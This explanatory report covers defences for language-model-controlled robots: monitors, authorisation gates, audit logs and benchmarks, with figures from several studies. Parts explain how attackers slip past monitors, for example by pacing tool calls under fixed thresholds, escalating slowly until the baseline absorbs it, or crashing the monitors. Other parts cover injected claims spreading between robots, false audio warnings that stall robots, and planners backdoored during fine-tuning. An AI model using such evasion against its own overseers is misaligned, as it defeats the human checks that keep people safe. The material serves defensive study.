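Obedience is the share of the attacker's accepted inputs that the first robot carried out. Infectiousness measures how far the unsafe actions spread to the other robots and gives more weight to those that pass through several robots. Both range from 0 to 1.

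| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo: obedience / infectiousness | Gemini 2.5 Flash: obedience / infectiousness | Kimi K2: obedience / infectiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse patrol | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.90 | 0.69 / 0.52 |
| Hospital | 0.73 / 0.65 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.52 |
| Cargo escort | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.63 |

The fastest attack, with Kimi K2 on the escort task, took an average of three rounds. Of 832 unsafe events, 512 (61.5%) came from messages that robots had forwarded, and 86 had travelled through at least five steps. Refusing direct requests did not protect the team. GPT-5.1 scored 100 out of 100 for resisting harmful prompts, yet reached 0.77 for obedience and 0.62 for infectiousness on the warehouse patrol.

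Obedience leaves out every input that the first robot rejected, so a score of 1.00 does not mean that every attempt worked. Infectiousness is weighted, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the robots misbehaved. Huang and colleagues also report a stealth score of 0.81 for the fastest attack. This is the share of messages sent by robots to each other rather than by the attacker, and it does not measure whether a monitor would have noticed the attack.

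*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising a team of robots in simulation. When the robots talked to one another without a central planner, the first robot and at least one other accepted an outsider's claim in 92.9% of cases, even with safety rules in the prompts. The rate was 45.5% when a central planner wrote an initial plan and 30.4% when the planner also revised it using the robots' feedback.

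The robots that only talked to one another had different tasks from the other two groups, which may explain part of that gap. The two designs with a central planner shared the same tasks, so they are easier to compare. On a joint patrol by ground robots and drones, the score for the spread of unsafe actions was 0.69 to 0.98 when the planner made only an initial plan, and 0.07 to 0.20 when it stayed involved. The central planner gave much less protection once the attacker controlled a robot on the team. On the same patrol, the other robots then acted on or relayed the attacker's messages in 87.7% to 97.9% of cases.

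A robot might reject a stranger's claim that a zone is clear but accept the same claim from another robot that is repeating the stranger. Authenticating the sender doesn't help, because the message did come from that robot. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the claim itself. Each message should include the claim's original source, supporting evidence and age, and whether it is an observation or an approval.

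One study tested a gate that checks agents' claims against local inspections or verified planner records and adds a warning to any it cannot confirm. With the Qwen3 model, the share of cases with a violation fell from 70.0% to 36.6% on average. The test covered one task for each way of organising the team, with three runs per setting. The language model could still act on a claim despite the warning.

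Blocking unconfirmed claims would be stricter but could leave the robots unable to coordinate. In the test with an outside attacker and robots that simply talked to one another, the gate could verify only 28 of 131 messages. A compromise would let robots share unconfirmed claims but require a local sensor reading before any robot moved in response to one.

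## Monitoring behaviour over time windows

A compromised agent can cause harm without sending any message or command that breaks a rule. Suppose a robot arm may reach up to 50 cm from its base and normally comes within 2 cm of that limit about twice an hour. One afternoon it does so 30 times in an hour. Every movement passes the authorisation gate and the safety gate because it stays inside the limit, but the pattern suggests that hostile input is steering the arm outwards or that its position estimate has drifted. To detect this, software has to compare the movements with earlier ones.

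Ranathunga and colleagues assign this monitoring to the behaviour layer, which should detect repeated movements near a boundary, unusual use of tools, and sequences of commands that gradually escalate. A delivery robot that starts reading its configuration every few minutes would count as unusual tool use. In a gradual escalation, a planner might request 0.10 m/s on one trip, 0.12 m/s on the next and so on, until the robot regularly drives just under the limit. A check on a planned sequence would also miss this, because each trip is a separate plan.

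### From recorded events to an alarm

A monitor first needs to record each event's time, the agent, the tool and its parameters, the decisions of the earlier gates, and what the robot then did. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also includes timeouts, repeated attempts, the state of the controllers, changes in the surroundings, and whether each action achieved its expected result. Refused requests belong in the record because an agent that keeps asking for a forbidden tool may be under attack. The records should come from the gates and controllers, since a manipulated planner could misreport its own actions.

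The monitor then turns the events in a time window into numbers called features, such as the number of calls to each tool, the share of movements that end near a limit, the highest speed and the number of refusals. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes detectors that use explicit signals like these from detectors that interpret an agent's actions in light of its task, often with a language model. A language model might detect that a delivery robot has no reason to read its configuration, which a simple count could miss. But the model may also have to process text that the attacker wrote.

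Next, the monitor compares each feature with the behavioural baseline. A simple measure is

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the value in the current window, μ the normal average and σ the normal spread (standard deviation). If the arm normally makes two near-limit movements an hour with a standard deviation of 1.4, an alarm at z = 4 would sound from the eighth such movement. The 30 movements in the example give z = 20.

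The same method works with images. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a detector that monitors a physical robot arm. It converts each camera frame into 2,048 numbers and raises an alarm when the distance from normal frames exceeds 29.7. The researchers chose that threshold using 692 labelled frames, a fifth of them abnormal. The detector recognised a hand blocking the arm. In one example, however, it missed a collision between the gripper and a door handle, which shows that a physically serious event can look almost normal in the features a monitor uses.

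### Fixed thresholds in ClawSentry

The simplest baseline is a threshold that an engineer sets in advance. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, give unusually concrete settings. ClawSentry is a security gateway for software agents such as Codex and Claude Code, and its developers did not test it on robots. It assigns a session risk score when calls arrive too fast:

| Pattern of calls | Session risk score |
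|---|---|
| 10 calls to one tool within 5 seconds | 2 |
| 20 calls to one tool within 60 seconds | At least 1 |
| 60 calls in total within 60 seconds | At least 1 |

It also counts recent high-risk actions and, in the settings used for testing, drops them from the count after 300 seconds. The overall score combines the session score with the danger of the tool, target and command, the trust placed in the agent, and any signs of prompt injection. In the high-security settings, ClawSentry multiplies the session score by 0.25 and treats a total of 0.5 as medium risk. The five-second burst therefore reaches medium risk by itself, while a session score of 1 reaches it only if another signal adds to the total. The gateway can allow an action, block it or defer it for review.

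These numbers would not transfer well to a robot. ROSClaw's planner took one to three seconds per turn, so with one call per turn it could not make 10 calls in five seconds. But it would make 20 to 60 calls a minute, so a robot driving by repeated velocity commands would trigger the 20-call rule during ordinary work. A robot needs thresholds based on its own planner's pace and on physical quantities, such as how often the robot approaches a limit.

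An attacker who knows a fixed threshold can also stay below it. An agent could make 1,140 calls an hour to one tool without breaking any of ClawSentry's frequency rules if it spaced them evenly, at 19 a minute. It could keep the count of recent high-risk actions low by waiting a little over five minutes between them.

ClawSentry partly addresses this by recording which effects it has refused during a session. It describes each action by its capability and target, so it can detect when a refused action is attempted again with different wording or through another tool. On a robot, this could help when a planner that is not allowed to navigate to Station 103 tries to reach it with raw velocity commands. The software would have to determine that both requests lead to the same place, which is harder than matching file names.

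In a test on a 60-case sample, attacks succeeded in 7 of 55 valid runs (12.7%) with the full system and 11 of 57 (19.3%) without this memory, a difference of only four attacks. Across five agents, the whole gateway reduced the attack success rate from 33.5–49.7% to 9.1–15.0%, but much of the protection came from reviewing software packages before use. Wang and colleagues did not test the frequency thresholds separately or use attackers who knew the rules.

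### Baselines that learn

An engineer can let software learn what is normal from past activity instead of choosing every number by hand. This suits robots that repeat the same job. According to *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021), internal models can accurately predict the sensor readings, movements and locations of a robot programmed for repetitive mechanical tasks, so any significant departure stands out. A robot with a language-model planner is less predictable, because it may receive a new task every few minutes and solve the same task differently each time.

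*TraceAegis* (2025), a defence for language-model agents, learns rules instead of averages. A language model reads examples of observed behaviour, gives similar actions a common name, keeps the conditions that appear in most examples, and discards outliers. For a robot, this could produce a useful rule such as "the gripper opens only after the arm reaches the tray". It could also discard a rare but legitimate action, such as retreating from a spill, and raise an alarm the next time the robot does it.

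Any single baseline becomes unreliable when a robot changes task. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, writes that for walking robots, fixed baselines cause false alarms when the robot changes mode, while adaptive ones take time to adjust. An attacker can also strike when the robot's movement naturally varies most.

Separate baselines for each task would help, because twenty near-limit movements might be normal while an arm packs a wide box but alarming while it tightens screws. The monitor should read the task from the signed mission, since a manipulated planner could report whichever task has the loosest baseline. A new task has no history, so the robot would need fixed limits and closer supervision until it had enough data for a baseline.

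### Intrusion detection on ROS 2

The most detailed public measurements come from a computer on a tram rather than a robot with moving parts. In *ROSpace*, Puccetti, Nardi and colleagues (2024) attacked this computer, which used ROS 2 to process video from passenger cameras. They recorded network packets on arrival and sampled the operating system and ROS 2 every 200 milliseconds. They alternated 30 seconds of normal operation with one of six attacks, which either gathered information about the system or tried to overload or crash it.

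The researchers first shuffled all the data points and trained two detectors on 60% of them. Isolation Forest, which looks for unusual points without using labels, caught 89.5% of attack points. XGBoost, which learns from labelled attacks, caught 99.7%. The paper gives false positive rates of 5.7% and 0.18%, but its formula divides false alarms by all alarms rather than by all harmless points. Because about 78% of the data came from attacks, the accuracy figures imply that Isolation Forest flagged about a fifth of the harmless points and XGBoost flagged less than 1%.

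Shuffling also made the test easier, because points from the same attack could appear in both the training and test data. In a more realistic test, the researchers kept the points from each attack together and measured how long XGBoost took to raise its first correct alarm. They capped false alarms at one per 10,000 harmless data points.

| Attack | Attacks detected | Average delay when detected |
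|---|---|---|
| Flood of connection requests | 65 of 105 | 13.1 s |
| Network scan | 160 of 162 | 6.7 s |
| IPv6 flood | 8 of 8 | 0.2 s |
| Crash of a ROS 2 program | 3 of 40 | 0.05 s |
| Search for ROS 2 programs | 5 of 78 | 5.6 s |
| Redirection of ROS 2 traffic | 2 of 78 | 20.1 s |

XGBoost detected most of the general network attacks but only 10 of the 196 aimed specifically at ROS 2. The short delay for crashes is an average over three detections and leaves out the 37 crashes that XGBoost missed. Some of the successful detections would also come too late to prevent an injury, since a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel more than 6 m during the average delay for a flood of connection requests.

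The cap of one false alarm per 10,000 data points is also looser than it appears. The harmless recordings contain at least 90 points a second, so the cap would allow a false alarm about every two minutes, unless the software grouped neighbouring alarms. The regular timing of the attacks may also have inflated the detector's results. *ROSPaCe*, the later journal version, adds a copy of the data with varied timings so that a detector cannot learn when an attack is due.

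None of these attacks gave a planner hostile instructions. They left traces in network traffic, memory use or ROS 2 messages, but a planner that follows a false sign may produce ordinary traffic. A monitor for language-model robots therefore also has to record tool calls and movements. There are few public tests of such monitors on physical robots.

### Learning from compromised behaviour

If an attacker is already active while software learns the baseline, the software may learn the attack as normal. Boone and Afghah (2025) give an example in *Securing Swarms*, using the tram data. They trained three standard detectors either on harmless data only or on an unlabelled mixture of harmless and attack data.

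| Detector | Attacks caught after clean training | Attacks caught after mixed training | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 86.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 20.9% |
| Gaussian mixture | 100% | 5.3% | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| LODA | 88.7% | 1.3% | 88.8% | 14.0% |

The collapse is larger than most robot owners should expect, because these detectors flag whatever is rare and attacks make up most of this dataset. After clean training, the Gaussian mixture model caught every attack, but its accuracy equals its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. That can happen only if it also flagged almost every harmless sample. By similar arithmetic, the other two detectors flagged about one harmless sample in ten.

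A baseline that starts clean can become contaminated later. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of computer security logs, notes that rules and statistical baselines detect abrupt changes well but can lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour persists and becomes part of the baseline. If a monitor compares each day with the day before and accepts increases of up to 20%, an attacker could raise the number of near-limit movements by 10% a day without triggering an alarm. After 15 days, the number would have more than quadrupled.

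An owner can reduce this risk by recording the first baseline during supervised work and storing a copy that the software cannot change. The monitor can then compare current behaviour with both the recent average and the original baseline. A person should approve any change to the original, as with a change to a safety limit. The robot also needs fixed limits, because driving into someone is unsafe even if it matches past behaviour.

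### A runtime monitor tested in simulation

Qin and colleagues used a simulated industrial arm on a mobile base to test a system that checks actions before they start, monitors them as they run and responds to problems. In half of the trials, the planner requested an unauthorised action. In the rest, the simulation introduced a violation after a permitted action began, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. They compared the system with alternatives including their own version of RoboGuard, which checks plans only before execution.

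| Measure | No checks | RoboGuard-style checks | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions intercepted | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Runtime violations detected | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Violations after which unsafe action continued | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries | 33.4% | 38.3% | 90.7% |

The system intercepted exactly as many actions without the monitor, so the 96.2% is evidence for checks before execution, not for monitoring. The monitor's contribution appears in the next two rows, where removing it from the full system returned unsafe continuation to 100%.

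The detection rate of 61.3% mostly restates an assumption. The simulated monitor did not have to recognise a violation from camera images or force readings. Instead, the researchers set its chance of detecting each violation at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment. All four environments were equally common, so the expected rate was

(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.60.

Qin and colleagues explain this and prove that the detection rate should equal the average sensitivity. The result confirms that the simulation behaved as designed, but a real monitor might detect far more or far fewer violations.

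The system detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, which also follows largely from the settings. The monitor was designed to react to people in only one of the four environments, the one meant for shared work, where its sensitivity was 0.9. The expected detection rate was therefore 0.9 / 4, or 22.5%. A technician who entered a supposedly empty workspace would get no protection from the monitor, although a separate safety gate might still stop the robot.

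Qin and colleagues then set the same sensitivity everywhere and varied it from 0 to 1. Detection rose from 0% to 96.4%, while unsafe continuation fell from 79.6% to 0%. Both measures improve as sensitivity rises, so the reason to choose a lower setting would be to reduce false alarms, which the comparison does not include. Unsafe continuation was below 80% even with sensitivity at zero, so something other than detection must have ended about a fifth of the violations.

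### Repeated checks and false alarms

A monitor that misses a violation may catch it at the next check. If each check detects it with probability s, and the misses are independent, the chance of detection within k checks is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

With s = 0.6 and k = 3, this gives 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. Qin and colleagues suggest that repeated checks explain why their detection rate was slightly above 60%. The effect must have been very small, because two independent checks at their four sensitivities would have raised the average to 79%.

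Real misses are often not independent. If a shelf hides a person from the camera, three checks of the same camera will all fail. Suppose 30% of violations occur in such blind spots and the monitor never detects them. To achieve the same average of 60% on a single check, it must detect about 86% of the others. Three checks then give

0.7 × (1 − 0.143³) ≈ 0.698,

so detection reaches about 70% instead of 93.6%, and more checks can never raise it above 70%. A second sensor in a different place would help more than repeating the same check.

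More frequent checks also create more opportunities for false alarms. An eight-hour shift contains 2,880 windows of 10 seconds. If 0.1% of normal windows trigger a false alarm, the expected number is

2,880 × 0.001 = 2.88,

or about three per shift. One operator could probably investigate three, but a fleet of 20 robots would produce about 58. Monitoring five unrelated features on one robot, each with the same false-alarm rate, would produce about 14.

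Most alarms may be false even when the monitor is good. Suppose an attack occurs once in 100 shifts and the monitor detects 93.6% of attacks. Over those 100 shifts, the monitor on a single robot would raise about 288 false alarms and, on average, fewer than one true alarm. The operator may stop paying attention, as with frequent approval requests.

If false alarms were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce them to about one every 350 shifts. The actual reduction would be smaller because false alarms tend to cluster, as a worn joint or an unusual load can affect many windows in a row. The monitor would also detect fewer attacks, since with s = 0.6 the chance of two successive detections is only 36%.

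### Choosing a window

Short windows are better for detecting sudden changes. Ten calls in five seconds stand out in a five-second window but could go unnoticed in a daily average. Long windows suit gradual changes, though they may take hours to produce an alarm. ClawSentry uses both 5-second and 60-second windows for calls to one tool, and a robot's monitor could add windows that cover an hour and a full shift.

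The position of a window matters too. If a monitor counts calls in separate five-second blocks, an attacker can make nine calls at the end of one block and nine at the start of the next. A sliding window, which always covers the last five seconds, would count all 18 together. The count should also persist after a restart or a new session.

For slow changes, a running total can work better than a long window. One common method, called CUSUM, calculates

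Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k),

where xₜ is the latest count, μ the normal average and k an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose the arm's near-limit movements rise from two an hour to four. This never reaches the earlier threshold of eight. With μ = 2 and k = 1, however, the total grows by one every hour and reaches an alarm level of six after six hours. A few busy hours can also push the total up, so the owner has to choose k and the alarm level using normal data.

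Monitoring behaviour over time windows mainly helps catch attacks and faults that develop over minutes or days. It does not replace the live limits on speed and distance.

### Responding in stages

An alarm rarely proves an attack, and stopping the robot can itself be dangerous, so the response should depend on the strength of the evidence and the possible harm. Ranathunga and colleagues propose repeating verification and reducing the agent's permissions. Qin and colleagues add pausing, stopping, returning to an earlier safe state and handing control to a person.

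| Response | When it fits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed verification | A mild deviation with no immediate danger | A manipulated planner can still have valid credentials |
| Reduced permissions | Repeated or unexplained deviations | The agent can still misuse the permissions it keeps |
| Pause | A danger that may pass, such as someone crossing the workspace | The robot may be holding a heavy load |
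| Stop | Dangerous movement or strong signs of compromise | The task remains unfinished |
| Recovery | A robot left in an unsafe or awkward position | Some physical effects are irreversible |

Renewed verification should cover more than the agent's login. The software can also check that the mission is still active, that nobody has changed the tools or safety settings, and that recent text in the planner's context came from permitted sources. Asking the planner whether it is behaving correctly would help little if hostile text remains in its context or memory.

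When doubts remain, the policy model cuts the agent's permissions until a person restores them. That person first needs to review the events behind the alarm and remove its cause, or the planner may repeat the behaviour.

Pausing a task preserves its state so that the robot can resume it. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, a mobile robot is fetching an object when a person comes close. The monitor pauses the robot and sends a query to a supervisor, and the robot resumes once the area is clear. If the robot's grip has become unstable, a separate recovery routine moves the object to a safe position. This routine also needs limits, since an attacker might deliberately trigger an alarm to make the robot perform a predictable movement.

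Recovering from a failure is less certain than stopping a program. The full system recovered from 90.7% of simulated failures, but its attempts to return to an earlier state succeeded only 53.3% of the time. Some actions could not be reversed, and each attempt to reverse the others had a preset success rate of 88% to 92%. A physical robot also cannot restore a broken glass or take back medicine that someone has used.

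A monitor must respond before the next harmful action. ClawSentry analyses tool results while the agent keeps working, so a warning can affect the next action only if the analysis finishes first. A late warning may be acceptable when an agent is reading documents, but the software should wait for the analysis before a robot makes an irreversible movement.

In the tram tests, some attacks crashed the monitors along with the ROS 2 programs, so the records stopped just when investigators would need them. Missing data should therefore trigger an alarm. The software that receives this alarm should run separately from the planner and the monitor, with its own way to slow or pause the robot.

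## When layers fail together or stop the robot

An attack that crashes a monitor along with the programs it watches removes two defences at once. How much five layers add to one depends on how often they fail together like this. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent. The chance that an attack passes all five is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Now suppose that in 1% of cases a shared fault disables every layer. The chance becomes

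0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01,

or about one in 100, which is a thousand times worse. Adding a sixth layer with the same weakness would barely change this figure, but halving the rate of the shared fault would halve it.

The calculation also assumes that all five layers can catch every attack, which is rarely true. In simulation, Qin and colleagues removed parts of their policy-checking system one at a time. The complete system stopped 97.2% of unauthorised actions in these runs. It stopped 50.9% without the stage that decides which functions an agent may use, and 56.7% without the stage that checks details such as speed and location. If the complete system stops whatever either stage would stop alone, the two stages overlapped on only

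50.9% + 56.7% − 97.2% = 10.4%

of the actions. Most of the rest met a single effective check.

### Faults that layers share

Repeating a check adds little if both passes use the same rules. Qin and colleagues' imitation of RoboGuard checked each action twice, the second time with force and speed limits 10% to 15% stricter. It stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, no more than a filter that checked each action once. An independent second pass of the same quality would have cut the share getting through from 3.8% to about 0.14%. The stricter limits made no difference because the violations involved missing permissions, forbidden zones and restricted objects.

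A similar problem arises when the same model both plans and judges. Running the judge in a fresh conversation removes the planner's earlier reasoning, but the judge still has the same weaknesses from training. In the tests with printed notes, some notes got past GPT-4o both as planner and as checker. A different model may help, though it could have similar weaknesses from training on similar data.

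A false position estimate can defeat several layers even when they share no software. If a robot mistakes Room 103 for Room 101, the authorisation gate doesn't catch the error, the safety gate measures distances from the wrong place on the map, and the behaviour monitor counts the movement as normal. A bumper or proximity sensor wired directly to the motor controller would still work because it doesn't use the map.

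Policies written by the same person can also share a mistake. Someone who wrongly believes that a corridor is empty at night may allow high speeds there in the mission, the safety rules and the behavioural baseline. Qin and colleagues suggest drawing rules from specialists, safety standards and operating experience, then testing them against hostile scenarios and relaxing them gradually. Having different people write a robot's mission policy and its physical limits would also help.

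The layers may also share a computer. An attacker with full control of a computer that runs the gate, registry, monitor and log can change all four, however well each one works. If the final limits run on a separate controller, the attacker must break into that too in order to change them.

### One path to the motors

Complete mediation is the principle that every request must pass a check. Qin and colleagues prove by contradiction that their system has this property. They assume that a request reached the robot without passing both stages of the policy check. The robot accepts commands only from the output of those stages, so the request must have gone through them. But a request stops if the first stage rejects it, or if the second denies it or refers it to a person, so it could not have reached the robot.

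The proof is logically sound, but it assumes, as part of the architecture's definition, that the robot has no other input. A real robot may not meet that condition. The researchers also audited 240,000 decision logs and found no action that had skipped a check. However, the checking software wrote those logs, so a command that bypassed it would have left no entry. The checks can also make wrong decisions. In one tally, the system allowed 17 of 507 unauthorised actions.

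On a ROS 2 robot, the owner has to make sure the assumption holds. *AuthGuard-R* proposes placing an enforcement program between the planner and the software that carries out actions. The settings below follow from how SROS2 assigns permissions.

| Route around the gate | How to close it |
|---|---|
| The planner publishes a velocity on `/cmd_vel` | Give the planner its own enclave, with permission only to send proposals to the gate |
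| The planner sends a goal to the navigation program, which publishes the velocity | Allow only the gate to send navigation goals |
| A program without credentials joins the network | Turn SROS2 on, set it to "Enforce" and refuse programs without credentials |
| Another program uses the gate's keys | Give the gate an enclave that no other program shares |
| The gate crashes and the planner connects directly | Make the gate mandatory at start-up and remove any fallback connection |
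| A joystick, maintenance tool or manufacturer's app sends commands outside ROS 2 | Disconnect it during autonomous work or route it through the gate |

The navigation program still needs permission to publish velocities, so an attacker who takes it over can drive the wheels. Another check between navigation and the motor driver would limit the damage. *AuthGuard-R* is untested in this arrangement.

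### What the guarantees depend on

Even with a single path, the guarantees in *AuthGuard-R* hold only if nine trusted components work correctly.

| Trusted component | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Mission compiler | It turns the operator's request into the wrong mission |
| Canonical encoder | It gives two missions the same bytes, so one signature covers both |
| Key store | A thief copies a key and signs new missions |
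| Authorisation gate | A bug makes it accept a forbidden action |
| Mission and nonce registry | A restored backup makes a completed mission active again |
| Clock | An attacker turns it back and revives an expired mission |
| State estimator | It places the robot in the wrong room |
| Safety gate | It has no rule against a dangerous movement |
| Emergency controller | It fails to stop the robot |

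The software that converts tool calls into standard actions and the low-level controller that drives the motors must also be correct. The proofs do not cover authorised operators with bad intentions, physical theft of keys or commands injected after the gate. The prototype's core is about 1,800 lines of Python, short enough for a reviewer to read in full. Position estimation and collision checking usually need far more code, so most of the software the owner must trust may be outside that core.

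The list deliberately omits the planner. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) showed that an attacker can compromise a planner during fine-tuning, before the owner installs it. Outside checks still apply because they compare the proposed action with the signed mission and the measured surroundings, regardless of why the planner proposed it. They can't stop a compromised planner from making bad choices that the mission allows.

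### Refusing by default

More layers also create more ways to interrupt legitimate work. Suppose each of five layers wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, independently of the others. The chance that a job of 20 actions finishes without interruption is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

When a check itself fails, the system must either allow the action or refuse it. *AuthGuard-R* refuses ordinary mission actions if a signature is invalid, a field is missing, the robot's state is out of date, or the registry or policy checker has an error. Qin and colleagues also refuse by default, but they warn that this can cause failures when timing is critical.

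Stopping isn't always safe. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and many walking robots need power to stay upright. An arm that has trapped someone's hand must release it. *AuthGuard-R* therefore allows a small set of pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. Each action should be allowed only under narrow conditions, since releasing a force could drop a heavy load on someone.

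Emergency actions skip the ordinary mission check, so they should start in response to sensor readings or a loss of contact, not the planner's description of events. Otherwise, a false sign could mislead the planner into moving the robot without a signed mission. The owner also needs to define when a recovery routine stops, since it could otherwise retry forever, as Qin and colleagues note.

### False warnings that keep a robot idle

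An attacker who only wants to stop a robot may not have to defeat a gate. The gates check actions that the planner proposes, so they have nothing to reject if the planner keeps waiting.

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether short false safety warnings in a robot's audio input could stop the robot from working. Steinberg and Gal simulated a household robot's decisions with four models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5 38B and Qwen3-VL 32B. Each model received a generated picture of a room, a task and a transcript of the audio, then chose an action. They compared an ordinary system prompt with six that contained a defence. They also tried three ways of routing the operator's orders: mixed with other speech, in audio labelled by speaker, and as separate text.

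They measured how often the robot stopped and how often the warning disrupted its work. Disruption included stopping, calling a person unnecessarily, and acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the task. The table shows averages across the four models for the five most effective warnings.

| Defence in the prompt | Stopped | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% |
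| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Slow down and ask instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Ignore all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Require three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

The defences prevented many stops, but much of the disruption continued in another form. When told to ignore audio, Qwen stopped in only 10% of cases but was disrupted in 98%, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings. This disruption rate was 31.5 percentage points higher than without an attack, so the warnings caused less than half of the disruption, although the paper gives lower baselines for Qwen elsewhere. The same instruction worked much better for Gemini, which was disrupted in 5% of cases.

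Ignoring audio also made the robot less safe, because all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. The prompt could not reliably help them tell a real warning from a false one, since both can use the same words.

Three different warnings stopped the robot in 79.2% to 98.3% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 38.3% to 74.2% for a single warning. Repeating the same warning had no consistent effect. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated different warnings as independent evidence, although all of them came through the same audio channel. A rule that counts consistent warnings has the same weakness, since it would also count warnings from one channel as independent.

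They recommend defences outside the prompt, including voice authentication before transcription, separate classifiers and hardware interlocks, but did not test any of them. Voice authentication alone would block a warning from a stranger who has seen a real danger. A robot could instead pause briefly for any warning while it checks other sensors, with a limit on how often unconfirmed warnings can pause it. A separate monitor could raise an alarm when the robot makes no progress towards its mission. These measures would limit, but not eliminate, the delay an attacker can cause.

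### Why the slowest decisions matter

Security checks take time, and the average can hide dangerous delays. Suppose 99 out of 100 decisions take 5 milliseconds and the other takes 2 seconds. The mean is only

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 2,000 ≈ 25 milliseconds.

A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels just over 1 cm in that time, but 1 m during the slow decision. At ten decisions a second, such a delay would occur about every ten seconds. *AuthGuard-R* therefore calls for reporting the median, 95th and 99th percentile decision times, both in normal use and under repeated attacks. Motion commands also need a short expiry time so the robot does not keep following an old command while it waits.

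In Qin and colleagues' simulation, 99% of checks before execution finished within 0.72 microseconds. That figure excludes communication between programs, which they estimate would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call in ROS 2. They consider this delay negligible next to an arm's control cycle of 1 to 10 milliseconds, but 500 microseconds is half of a 1-millisecond cycle, and a typical range does not show how long rare delays last.

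Checks that use a second language model are much slower. In Xie and Wei-Kocsis's tests, one such check raised the response time from under a second to 8 or 9 seconds. Even with the check, harmful commands reached the robot in about 20% of attack trials, down from 83%. A check this slow is better suited to reviewing a mission before it starts.

### What an audit log can prove

After an accident, investigators need to know which actions the gate approved and whether anyone has changed the records since. *AuthGuard-R* links its records in a hash chain. In simplified notation, the fingerprint of record i is

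Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where rᵢ contains the mission, action, robot state, time, decision and a digest of the evidence. Each fingerprint depends on the one before. If an attacker changes record 40 from "accept" to "reject", its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one.

The chain alone does not reveal tampering by an attacker who controls the whole log. The attacker can edit record 40 and recalculate all the later fingerprints, or delete the last 20 records, and the chain will still pass every internal check. Investigators need an outside anchor, a copy of a recent fingerprint that the attacker cannot change. If the chain no longer leads to that fingerprint, someone has altered the log.

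Records made after the latest anchor remain exposed, so anchoring once an hour could leave up to an hour of records unprotected. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems anchor after every privileged action. It lets the system anchor by signing the latest fingerprint or sending it to a separate trusted service. If the signing key is on the robot, an attacker who takes over its computer could sign a false chain, so the separate service is safer.

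An anchored log shows that the records have not changed since the anchor, but not that they were accurate or complete. If the position estimate was wrong, the log will record the wrong room. A command that bypassed the gate won't appear in the log, but investigators could look for one by checking the motor controller's separate records for movements without a matching approval. The log may also contain private locations and images, so it needs encryption and restricted access.

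### Testing more than blocked attacks

A robot that never moves would get a perfect score on a test that counts only blocked attacks. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes also testing how robots handle changing conditions, recovery, software upgrades, human override and audit records. The study tested four systems, including imitations of two published robot planners, using 125 scenarios in a household simulator. There were 25 scenarios each for unauthorised actions, changing conditions, recovery, upgrades and override.

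| System | Governance score, 0 to 1 | Tasks completed | Overrides detected | Overrides obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that picks the most feasible action | 0.72 | 89.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Planner that considers only task success | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Planner that writes control code | 0.64 | 88.0% | 56% | 40% |
| Planner with policy checks | 0.94 | 69.6% | 100% | 100% |

The systems without policy checks completed almost the same share of tasks as the planner that had them, but only one of these systems responded to human override. In the tests of unauthorised actions, only the planner with policy checks recorded its authorisation decisions.

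Its protection came with a drop of about 20 percentage points in task completion. Almost half of that drop came from the override scenarios, where it completed 52% of tasks while the two planners that ignored overrides completed 100%. Some of the overrides told the robot to stop, so part of the drop may come from the robot obeying them.

The recovery tests were less useful, because all four systems scored between 0.997 and 1 even though each completed fewer than half of the tasks in those scenarios. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the tests were not demanding enough. They designed the benchmark to avoid rewarding blanket refusal, but one part of the governance score counts only violations, so a robot that refused everything would get full marks on that part. Readers need to consider the governance score together with the share of completed tasks.

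The same researchers wrote the policies, the correct answers and the system that scored highest. The scenarios contained faults and conflicting rules but no attacker who adapted to the defences. Nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents on real robots. Even so, robot builders can use the benchmark to measure how much their checks hinder the robot as well as how much protection they provide.

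Recovery also matters after a software update, which can change several layers at once. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots that installed updates without checks were activating unsafe versions 60% of the time by the sixth round. Staged checks prevented all unsafe activations but reduced task success from 72.9% to 67.4%. When an approved update later caused problems, returning to the old version worked in 79.8% of cases, so a robot also needs a safe fallback for when that fails.
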